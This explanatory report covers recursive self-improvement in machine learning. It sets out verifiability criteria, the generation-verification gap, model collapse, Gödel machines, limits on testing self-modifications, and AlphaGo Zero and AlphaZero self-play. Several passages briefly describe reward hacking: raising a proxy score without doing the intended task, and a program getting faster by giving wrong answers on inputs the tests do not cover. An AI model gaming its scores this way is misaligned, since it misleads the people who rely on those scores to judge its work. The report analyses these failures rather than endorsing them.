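# Recursive self-improvement in machine learning: whether clear rules and objectives let a system quickly become best at a task

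## The claim, its terms and its conditions

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's own output makes it better at a task, and each gain also makes it better at producing the next. The idea dates from the 1960s. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs acquire skills from data or practice instead of hand-written instructions. It has since produced many systems that improve themselves in a weaker sense, with the clearest successes on tasks with clear rules. Those successes suggest the forecast that wherever a task has clear rules and people agree on what counts as doing it well, a system can practise by itself and will soon do the task better than anyone.

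Chess is the standard example. Suppose a program starts with only the rules and has no record of human games or advice on strategy. Its first moves are random. It plays both sides of a game, the rules determine who won, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that the winner's moves become slightly more likely. After millions of games it plays better than any human. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess in broadly this way in 2017.

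Chess is a *rule-governed task* because its rules fully specify the permitted moves and their consequences. The *objective* is the quantity that training or selection increases, in this case the rate of winning. A *verifier* is any procedure that determines whether, or how far, an attempt succeeded, such as a game's rules, a program's tests or a proof checker. A *simulator* is a program that reproduces a task's rules, so that each attempt takes few resources and the system can start over. The *policy* is the part of a system that chooses the next move, word or action. *Reinforcement learning* is training that makes a policy's rewarded actions more likely, and *self-play* is training in which a system generates its own opponents or problems.

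Other terms come from work on language models, which first learn by predicting text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the resulting base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a language model on answers that a program can check. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described RLVR as the major new stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). A *scaffold* is the set of prompts, tools, memory and code around a language model that lets it act as an agent. The *generation-verification gap* is how much better a system is at judging answers than at producing them. A model with a wide gap can sometimes learn from its own judgments where no outside checker exists.

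A *proxy* is a measurable score that stands in for what people want, and *reward hacking* means raising the score without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. Forecasters use *returns to research*, or r, for the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling cumulative effort quadruples efficiency if r is 2, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if r is 0.5.

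*Self-improvement*, recursive or not, is any process in which a system's own output makes it better at a task. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, adds that "better" always means better according to some evaluator. It traces the typical failures of self-improving systems to this dependence on an evaluator.

### Three claims in one forecast

The forecast combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The mastery claim is that a system can become the best at the task. The speed claim is that it can do so quickly. The recursive claim is that the system also becomes better at improving itself.

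Mastery can come slowly even when the objective is clear. Biologists long wanted to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, and a biennial competition called CASP had tested the best computer predictions since 1994. Predictions did not reach accuracy within the width of an atom until DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 in 2020. Demis Hassabis (2024), the company's chief executive, recounted this history in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*. He said that AlphaFold's training drew on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over decades, and that a single structure could take years. Whether this counts as quick depends on whether one includes the time spent collecting the data or only the time spent training the program.

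The recursive claim goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The argument depends on the machine's ability to design other machines. A system that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not meet Good's definition, and its skill gives no reason to expect that it could design a successor.

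A system can master a task without improving the way it learns, so evidence of mastery is not evidence of recursive self-improvement. Self-play contains a loop, because a stronger player provides stronger opposition and therefore better practice. But people wrote the learning procedure, and it stays the same from the first game to the last. What a chess program learns about rook endings does not improve that procedure.

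Gains can also fade when a program works on itself. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Roman Yampolskiy (2015) requires of a recursive system "that it gets better at getting better". A program that speeds up other programs by rewriting them can fail this test when applied to its own source code. As an illustration, the first pass might yield a 20% gain and the second 3%, with no further gain after a few more passes. The rewritten program runs faster but has the same optimisations, so it soon runs out of places to apply them.

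*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) turns the distinction into tests. Let J be a performance score, L a system before training, and L′ the system that a training procedure produces from L on a fixed budget. The system has improved at its task if

J(L′) > J(L).

Now let I be an improver, a component that takes a record of failures F and returns a new training procedure. Write K₀ for the improver's knowledge before earlier rounds of repair and K₁ for its knowledge after them. The improver has gained from experience if, on new failures held out from everything it has learned from,

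J(I with K₁, applied to F) > J(I with K₀, applied to F).

The improver must use what it learned from past repairs to produce a better training procedure. An experimenter can check this by withholding those lessons and leaving the improver otherwise unchanged. A harder test is whether the improver can use such knowledge to revise itself into a better improver. The chess program passes the performance test, but the other two do not apply to it because no part of it produces new training procedures.

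Some systems fall between these cases. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) discusses a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The improvement is persistent because the changes carry over into later work. It is recursive only if the new code also changes how the agent generates, evaluates or accepts future changes, which cannot be determined from a higher score on programming tasks.

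Definitions of the recursive claim also differ in strength. The economist Tom Cunningham (2026) collected them, from Good onwards, in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the speed-up compounds. Company productivity figures could support the prosaic version long before they supported the maximalist one. But a rise in AI's share of the work would not be enough to establish even the prosaic version. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the improvements of one cycle must add to the capacity for the next, whether the loop runs through one program or through an organisation of people, AI agents and computers.

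The forecast about clear rules seems to belong to the more modest end of this range. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or methods of improvement. Chess is bounded because its rules and objective are fixed. Nearly all the research in the 1,250 papers is also bounded.

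### Four lists of conditions

Several researchers have tried to say which tasks machine learning will master. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell wrote an early list, with eight criteria for tasks suited to the methods of the time. According to Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, the task should:

1. map well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs;
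2. have large digital data sets of such pairs, or allow people to create them;
3. give clear feedback, with definable goals and metrics;
4. involve no long chains of reasoning that depend on diverse background knowledge or common sense;
5. require no detailed explanation of how the system reached a decision;
6. tolerate errors;
7. not change rapidly over time;
8. require no specialised dexterity or mobility.

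They explained that games such as chess and Go were exceptions to the fourth criterion because a computer can simulate them quickly and with perfect accuracy, and so collect millions of correctly labelled examples. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric*, researchers later used an expanded rubric to score every task in O*NET, a database of occupations.

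That fourth criterion has held up poorly. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) cites AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, DeepMind's 2024 mathematical systems, as demonstrations that a self-improvement loop can work when the verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer. Proofs are long chains of reasoning, so the apparent limit on reasoning in 2017 was at least partly a lack of ways to check it.

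In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis listed three features of a suitable problem: a massive combinatorial search space, with far too many possible solutions to try one by one; a clear objective function to optimise against; and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Go, with about 10^170 possible positions, met the third condition with a simulator, while protein folding met it with data.

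Karpathy's essay *Verifiability*, from late 2025, lists three conditions that let a system practice a task. The environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can begin; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. The essay compares this with the 1980s, when a forecaster could predict which jobs computers would take over by asking which tasks people could *specify*, such as typing and bookkeeping, because programmers had to write out every step. Forecasters should now ask which tasks people can *verify*, because training can find a method that nobody knows how to write down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar position by considering costs. It argues that people can safely hand a task to a machine when the machine costs less than a worker and its output is cheap enough to check, even if fully specifying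 the task would be impossibly expensive.

The AI researcher Jason Wei offers the most detailed conditions and the boldest prediction. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do, a sudoku being one. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Verifiability has five parts:

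1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Wei's explanation is that a neural network learns most when training can take many steps and each step provides a lot of information. People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing materials in advance. An answer key lets anyone mark a competition problem, and a good set of test cases lets anyone check solutions to many programming exercises.

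All four lists require a measurable objective and a large supply of experience, whether from records, a simulator or repeated attempts. They differ on the other conditions. Karpathy requires an automated reward but doesn't require it to match what people want, and that mismatch allows reward hacking. Wei at least addresses the mismatch with a low-noise condition, but leaves out resetting. Only Hassabis requires a huge search space, which is more a reason to use learning than a condition for its success, since a computer can search a small space exhaustively. Only Brynjolfsson and Mitchell require the task to stay stable. In their example, spam filters keep up with spammers partly because new emails arrive quickly relative to how fast spam changes.

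Wei's law has two weaknesses. First, it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so a defender can dismiss any failure by saying that no solution was within reach. Second, its main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and these are a skewed sample. Wei remarks that benchmarks failing the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. A fair test must also include tasks that are hard to check, which requires separate evidence.

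None of the lists includes a condition about improving the process that improves the system. Even a task that met every listed condition would therefore support the mastery claim and perhaps the speed claim, but not the recursive claim.

### Four tasks against Wei's five properties

Wei judges that the puzzle of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons has all five properties. The results are less uniform for the four more familiar tasks below. Wei discusses only one of them, the diet, so the marks are this report's application of the list.

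| Task | Agreed truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Over many games | Over many games |
| Writing a proof in a formal language | Yes, for the formal statement | Usually | Yes | Yes, for the formal statement | No |
| Speeding up a program | Mostly | Depends on the program | Yes, given enough machines | Fairly | Yes |
| Recommending a diet | Partly | No | Poorly | No | Only through proxies |

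The rules of chess determine the result of a game unambiguously, but one result is a noisy measure of how well somebody plays and gives almost no information about which move was the mistake. Playing many games solves this. Self-play has another advantage not on the list, which is that the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Even two programs that move at random will therefore sometimes reach checkmate, so training has wins and losses to learn from at the start.

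A formal proof is close to the opposite case. Mathematicians write it in a language precise enough for a small program, the kernel, to check every step, so persuasive wording cannot get a false step accepted. The formal statement may still fail to capture the theorem that people had in mind. The weak point is that a proof can only pass or fail. Wei replies that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a continuous score. That works for a collection of problems of mixed difficulty, but not for one hard theorem. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of proving the theorem on each attempt, a thousand attempts have about a 0.1% chance of producing even one success. If they all fail, the average score is zero, which gives training no direction.

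Speeding up a program gives a smooth score, unlike proof, since a run that takes 9.1 seconds beats one that takes 9.3. Checking a short routine takes moments, while checking a program that trains a large AI model may take weeks. Timings vary from run to run, but this noise is harmless. Incomplete tests are a harmful source of noise, because a program can become faster by giving wrong answers on inputs the tests don't cover.

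Checking a diet takes much longer than proposing one. It would take years to find out whether Wei's example, "Eat only bison and broccoli", benefits a general population. Every trial needs its own volunteers, who may not stick to the diet. Blood pressure or weight would give an earlier and finer-grained score, but each is a proxy for health. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this kind of situation "shaky" verification and cites thalidomide, which chemists could synthesise before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

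People also disagree about what a good diet is, because some want a long life and others want to enjoy their food. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that where such disagreement is irreducible, no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate. A deterministic verifier always returns the same verdict on the same question and answer. If the answer is right for one person and wrong for another, the verdict is wrong for one of them, however much data or computing power went into the verifier.

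### When rules and objectives come apart

The phrase "clear rules and objectives" combines two separate conditions, because a task can have clear rules without a clear objective. Composing a beautiful chess problem, a position in which the solver must find a surprising forced mate, follows the same rules as playing chess. A computer can confirm that the mate works and that no other first move achieves it, but human judges decide whether the problem is beautiful, and they often disagree. The same difficulty arises with higher stakes in drawing electoral districts, where the law may state precisely which maps are allowed while the parties disagree about which of those maps is fair.

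Protein folding had a clear objective but no usable rules. The physics is known in principle, but Hassabis described no fast and accurate simulator in which a program could practise as AlphaZero practised chess. Experimental data took the simulator's place, so data can substitute for rules, though collecting it takes time and laboratory work. An objective is harder to replace, because people disagree about the preference that the data would have to record. This may be why Hassabis accepts either data or a simulator but offers no alternative to the objective.

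AI research is itself a task, but it meets the two conditions unevenly. If it fully met them, the mastery claim would lead to the recursive one, because a system that became best at AI research would be the kind of machine designer that Good's argument requires. Some of the work comes close. Lowering pretraining loss on a fixed computing budget and making training code run faster both have clear, graded scores, but choosing which problem to work on does not. In a conversation at Davos in January 2026, which the World Economic Forum published, Hassabis said that coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because their output is verifiable, and that coming up with the right question is much harder. He also said that it remains to be seen whether the self-improvement loop can close without a human in it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected the loop to move faster than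 most people imagine, but named parts of it that AI cannot simply speed up, including chip manufacturing and the time it takes to train a model.

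## What theory says about a system improving itself

The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that processing alone cannot add information to what a system already holds. A language model that writes answers, grades them and trains on the best ones receives no information from outside. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask why anyone should expect such a model to get better, given this limit.

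A system can hold information without being able to use it. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but someone who starts from 8,051 has to search for the factors. The factors follow from the number and the rules of arithmetic, so finding them adds no information in the technical sense. It still takes work, and a person who remembers the result can answer at once next time. Similarly, the rules of chess already determine the best moves in every position, and AlphaZero's training used computation to turn some of those consequences into quick judgements.

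A chess program can use the rules of the game to check its results. A language model without an answer key can only use its own judgement, so how much it can improve depends on its generation-verification gap, which is how much better it is at judging answers than at producing them.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this gap into a measurable quantity. Let J(f) be the average score of model f's answers on a task. A verifier g, which may be the same model, grades the answers, and a filter discards those with low grades. Write f[g] for the answers that remain. The gap is then

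gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

If a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and 50% once it discards the answers it grades poorly, the gap is 10 percentage points. Training on the remaining answers then teaches the model to reach the higher accuracy without the filter. One round improves accuracy by at least the gap minus whatever training loses by copying those answers imperfectly. The answers must also vary, because filtering identical answers changes nothing.

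Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models from 2024 or earlier, drawing 128 answers to each question. Under nearly every grading method, the smallest models had no positive gap on mathematics problems, even though they solved some of them. With the more reliable grading methods, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew with the computing power used for pretraining.

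The type of task mattered too. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time but had a gap of less than one point. Checking a date of birth takes the same knowledge as recalling it. A person can check a finished four-by-four sudoku grid in seconds, yet the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 2% of these puzzles and had no gap. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9% and had a gap of 17 points. Wei's "verifier's law" treats ease of checking as a property of the task, but for a model that grades itself, it also depends on whether the model can check.

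### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues attribute a language model's unused ability to the difficulty of finding its most probable answer. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable one can be intractable because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. *Sharpening* is training that moves a model's probability towards the answers it is most confident in. In the version they analyse mathematically, confidence is the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of questions, it gives the original model's most probable answer with probability at least 1 − δ.

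If the original model gives its most probable answer one time in a hundred, a method that samples answers needs about a hundred attempts to see it once. The *coverage coefficient* C is the average of this number over questions. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C. Filtering the answers and training on the best comes close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on C, but only under extra assumptions about the model's structure.

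These guarantees are about reaching the most probable answer, which may be wrong. Experiments gave mixed results on whether the answers a model is more confident in are more likely to be correct. In one, Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, generated 50 answers per question and was trained on the most probable ones. Accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics problems rose by 19% relative to the original model's default answers, but by only 2% on elementary-school problems. In some other cases, drawing more answers made the results worse, partly because the most probable answer was often a short one that left out the reasoning.

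### Why the gains stop

Selection stops helping once a model's first answers are the ones it would have selected. Song and colleagues found that on elementary mathematics problems, the gain from selection fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The answers also became less varied. With many attempts per question, the trained models solved fewer questions than before, perhaps because the filter had removed rare correct answers that the model did not recognise as correct.

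Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, fitted a curve to this decline. They measure the gap G by the model's uncertainty about its answers, and assume that G shrinks at a rate proportional to its distance from some final value G∞:

dG/dt = −c(G − G∞), so G(t) = G∞ + (G₀ − G∞)e^(−ct).

If one round removes half of that distance, the next removes a quarter of it and the one after an eighth. The final gap between judging and answering need not be zero, so some ability to judge may never turn into ability to answer. The equation is not derived from how neural networks learn, but it fitted ten rounds of training well. Over those rounds, Phi-4-mini's score on difficult mathematics problems from its training set rose from 30% to 45%.

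Outside help raised the limit in some cases. When Sun and colleagues added answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, a small Llama model scored about 53% on the difficult problems instead of 49%. It did not improve on the elementary ones, where the stronger model's answers were no better than those the small model could already select.

This is close to the opposite of recursive self-improvement, because each gain narrows the gap that makes the next gain possible. The process can continue only if something widens the gap again, such as new data or a better verifier.

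### Harder tasks need better verifiers

An outside verifier such as a test suite can keep the gap open, but how well it works depends on how often the solver is right. Suppose a solver is right on 1% of attempts, and a verifier accepts every right answer and 0.1% of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 1,000 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so about 91% of the accepted answers are right. If the solver is right on only 0.01% of attempts at a harder task, the same verifier accepts 10 right answers and about 100 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right.

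In general, if the solver is right with probability p and the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability f, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

To keep the share at 91% on the harder task, f would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.001%.

Training on the accepted answers helps at first, because 9% of them are correct, about 900 times the original 0.01%. Suppose the model learns to reproduce them exactly, so it is now right 9% of the time. Whether a second round of filtering helps depends on the kind of mistake the verifier makes. If its mistakes are random, the second round raises the share of correct answers to 99%. If they are systematic, as with a test suite that never tries negative numbers, a wrong answer that passed once will pass every time. The verifier then accepts everything the model produces, the gap is zero, and accuracy stays at 9%.

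Real verifiers may do worse than this calculation suggests, because f can rise as the solver improves. When Song and colleagues kept the verifier fixed and used stronger models to generate the answers, the gap shrank. They attributed this to subtler errors. A proof checker avoids this problem because it accepts no invalid proofs. The solver still has to find a valid proof, which takes 10,000 attempts on average if p is 0.01%.

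### Training without a filter

Without a verifier, training a model on its own output can make the model worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this effect *model collapse* and found that rare features of the original data disappear first. Sampling alone can cause this. A word that makes up one in a thousand words of real text has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 words. If the word is absent, a model that learned its vocabulary only from that sample would never produce it, and neither would any later model that learned only from that model's output.

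Errors also build up. Suppose a program estimates the average height of a population from 100 measurements. It then invents 100 heights scattered around its estimate, makes a new estimate from the invented heights alone, and repeats. Every round adds a fresh sampling error, so after k rounds the expected squared error is k times what it was after the first. Now suppose the program keeps the real measurements and every invented batch, and averages them all. Each new batch then has less influence than the one before, and the expected squared error never exceeds

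1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

times its initial value. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this kind of reply in 2024: collapse comes from replacing real data, and accumulating real and synthetic data together prevents it.

Keeping the real data only limits the damage, since the estimate of the average height never improves on the first one. A verifier can do more because its verdicts add information that the samples lack. Song and colleagues describe a reliable verifier as one of the most effective protections against collapse, and say that mixing human and synthetic data is standard practice in training language models. Collapse is therefore a reason to avoid careless self-training, but a weak argument against self-improvement in general.

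### The Gödel machine

The recursive claim requires a system that can also change how it improves, and none of the systems above does. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, provided that it first proves the rewrite worthwhile. The design, which takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, works as follows:

1. The designer writes an ordinary problem solver, which need not be good, and a program that searches for proofs.
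2. The designer adds axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect in its remaining lifetime.
3. While the solver works on its task, the searcher tries out candidate rewrites together with proofs about them.
4. The search succeeds when it proves that making a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than carrying on with the present code.
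5. The machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the solver, the proof searcher or even the utility function.

If the machine keeps its present code, it continues to search and may find a better rewrite later. A successful proof therefore shows that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. The proof must also cover everything the new code will do, including its own later rewrites. The machine can adopt a new utility function only if the change is an improvement according to the old one, so it cannot simply switch to an easier goal.

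In theory, this is full recursive self-improvement. The difficulty is finding the proofs. Some are easy, such as a proof that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change, which it almost certainly is. But the searcher in Schmidhuber's example gives less time to longer proof-writing programs. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets 1/10^20 of the time. This factor counts as a constant in the theory because it does not grow with the difficulty of the problem.

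A faster searcher would still need suitable axioms. Nobody knows how to write axioms that would prove a lower learning rate will make a particular neural network better at translation. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) attribute the practical difficulty to this problem rather than to any conflict between logic and uncertainty. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) adds that such frameworks leave open whether a system that modifies itself will still generalise to cases it has not seen.

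Schmidhuber responds to worries about provability by arguing that humans cannot do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. This seems hasty, because people regularly improve learning systems without proofs, by trying a change and measuring the result. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself, does the same, using benchmark tests in place of proofs.

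A system that tries enough changes will eventually adopt some that only looked good by chance. In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, a program used eight quick comparisons to decide whether to adopt each change. Within 40 rounds, 76.5% of runs had accepted at least one change that was no improvement. Wu and colleagues propose testing each candidate on fresh data and making the permitted error rates of all the tests add up to a fixed total. If the total is 5%, the first test might get 2.5%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.4%. The chance of ever accepting a non-improvement then stays at or below 5%, however long the process runs. With a standard test, however, confirming an improvement half as large takes about four times as many comparisons. The method also doesn't help the system find improvements to test.

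### No test accepts all and only real improvements

A system that requires proof of improvement will miss some real improvements, and one that relies on measurements will sometimes accept false ones. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no computable test can avoid both errors on every program. In their setup, a test V takes the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and must always finish with a verdict. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise.

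Suppose a perfect V existed. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. Now write q so that it runs V on the pair (p, q) and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

- If V accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no improvement, so V was wrong to accept it.
- If V rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is an improvement, so V was wrong to reject it.

V fails either way, so no perfect V exists. The program q has to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some behaviour scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out a general procedure for deciding any non-trivial property of what programs do. They extend their argument to tests that only have to find one improvement among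 a set of proposals. They also show that no randomised test that always finishes can keep its chance of error at or below one third on *every* pair of programs.

The theorem still allows a test that fails on some programs but works on those that developers encounter. It also allows a test that makes only one kind of error, such as the Gödel machine's proof requirement. With sound axioms, this requirement never accepts a false improvement, though it must miss infinitely many real ones. The theorem does not apply to human judgement.

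Restricting the task removes the obstacle. Suppose the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, and the list of proposals is finite. A computer can then run every proposal and find any improvement. The self-referring q can't defeat this test, because it would have to run the whole test inside itself and would exceed the time limit. Chess games under rules that limit their length are bounded in this way, and so is the checking of a finished proof. The theorem therefore doesn't count against the mastery claim, but it matters for the recursive claim, where the test may have to cover everything a new program will ever do.

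Bounded tests can still mislead over many rounds. In a ten-task version of a case constructed by Moser and colleagues, the first program solves every task, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5 while the true score has fallen from 10 to 5, yet every update would have passed a perfect test of the measured score. An occasional check with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

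### How far the theory reaches

Impossibility theorems of this kind rule out a guarantee that a test will work on every program, but they don't establish how often the test will fail. Rice's theorem also implies that no program can find every bug in every other program, yet software companies still test their code and find most of the bugs that matter to them.

The theory of the generation-verification gap makes predictions that are easier to check, and the evidence broadly agrees with them. Chen and colleagues rank sources of feedback from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's unaided assessment of itself, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement follows the same order. This gives the theory some support, but the pattern may also reflect the large amount of research effort devoted to formal domains such as mathematics and code. The finding that gains end after two or three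 rounds comes from older models that graded their own answers to a fixed set of questions, so it does not apply to a system with a sound outside verifier and a supply of new problems. The theory also does not predict how fast such a system would improve, so it cannot establish that the system would quickly become best at a task.

Another open question is whether a fixed verifier can guide research that changes how a problem is formulated. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that it often cannot, because the value of a new concept may appear only in later work that the concept makes possible. One of their examples is entropy, which proved useful through theories and technologies that nobody could have scored when physicists introduced it. But some new concepts improve results on existing measures. Researchers accepted attention, the central mechanism in modern language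 models, partly because it raised scores on established translation tests, so a verifier using only those tests could have selected it.

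## Game-playing programs trained by self-play

The forecast is most likely to be right for board games, because they meet the conditions that all four lists share. If self-play falls short there, the cause cannot be a vague objective or a slow verifier.

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program in the 1950s that learned partly by playing against a copy of itself. It moved its estimate of each position towards the estimate it reached a few moves later, a method now called temporal-difference learning. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, combined this method with a neural network in TD-Gammon, which came close to the best human backgammon players. Self-play later worked in several other games, but programmers usually helped, for example by picking out the important features of a position or setting sensible starting values for the pieces. In Go, temporal-difference learning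 from self-play reached only a weak amateur level. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates world-champion play in Go to 2016, more than 20 years after TD-Gammon, when DeepMind combined deep reinforcement learning with tree search.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The 2016 program, AlphaGo Lee, first learned from the moves of human experts. It beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. DeepMind then built a version that used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe this program, AlphaGo Zero, whose training repeats one cycle:

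1. A neural network takes a position as input and returns two things: a probability p for every possible move, and a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will lose or win.
2. A tree search runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, using the network to decide which moves to explore and how good the resulting positions are.
3. The program plays a move that the search favours, for both sides, until the game ends.
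4. The rules determine the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
5. Training adjusts the network so that p moves towards the search's preferences and v moves towards z.
6. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and takes over the production of training games if it wins more than 55%.

The search improves on the network's first guess. In each simulation, it starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move a with the highest total of

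Q(a) + U(a), where U(a) = k × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, and P(a) is the network's probability for it. N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N is the total number of simulations, and k is a constant. U is therefore a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. As the bonus shrinks, the search spends most of its simulations on moves that keep leading to good positions. The share of simulations that each move receives, written π, is usually a much better guide to play than p.

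Training then minimises the loss function

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the player went on to win, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 when v was 0.2, but only 0.16 when v was 0.6. The second term, a sum over moves, penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and the search results. If the network gave two moves 50% each but the search sent 75% of its simulations through one of them, the penalty is 0.69. It falls to 0.56 if the network changes its probabilities to match the search's 75% and 25%. The third term is the sum of the squares of the network's parameters θ, multiplied by a small constant c, which discourages the network from memorising individual games.

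The network learns to give immediately an answer that took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from this better first guess and improves on it again. Search kept producing better moves than the network alone, and the rules scored every finished game, so a losing style could not be rated as good. This is why the gains did not stop after two or three rounds, as they did when Song and colleagues trained language models on the models' own judgements.

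Search still made AlphaGo Zero much stronger at the end of training. The strongest version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but 3,055 when it played the move its network gave the highest probability. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about three games in four. If the Elo formula holds over so wide a range, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

### Games played and hours taken

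AlphaZero is a more general version of the same method. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained separate copies for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, keeping nearly all the settings the same. AlphaZero also allows for draws, and it updates one network continually instead of replacing it only when a new version beats it in a contest.

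| Program and game | Training time | Self-play games | Time to pass an earlier champion | Match result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3 days | 4.9 million | 36 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero with a larger network, Go | 40 days | 29 million | Not reported | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
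| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Master, the opponent in the 40-day test, had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. AlphaZero's chess result against Stockfish is less conclusive than the Go results. Chess programmers objected that Stockfish's fixed minute per move and small memory table handicapped it. Even so, AlphaZero lost no games while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

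Self-play produced a stronger player than training on human examples. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network identical to the self-taught player's to predict the moves of human experts. The human-trained network started out stronger and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

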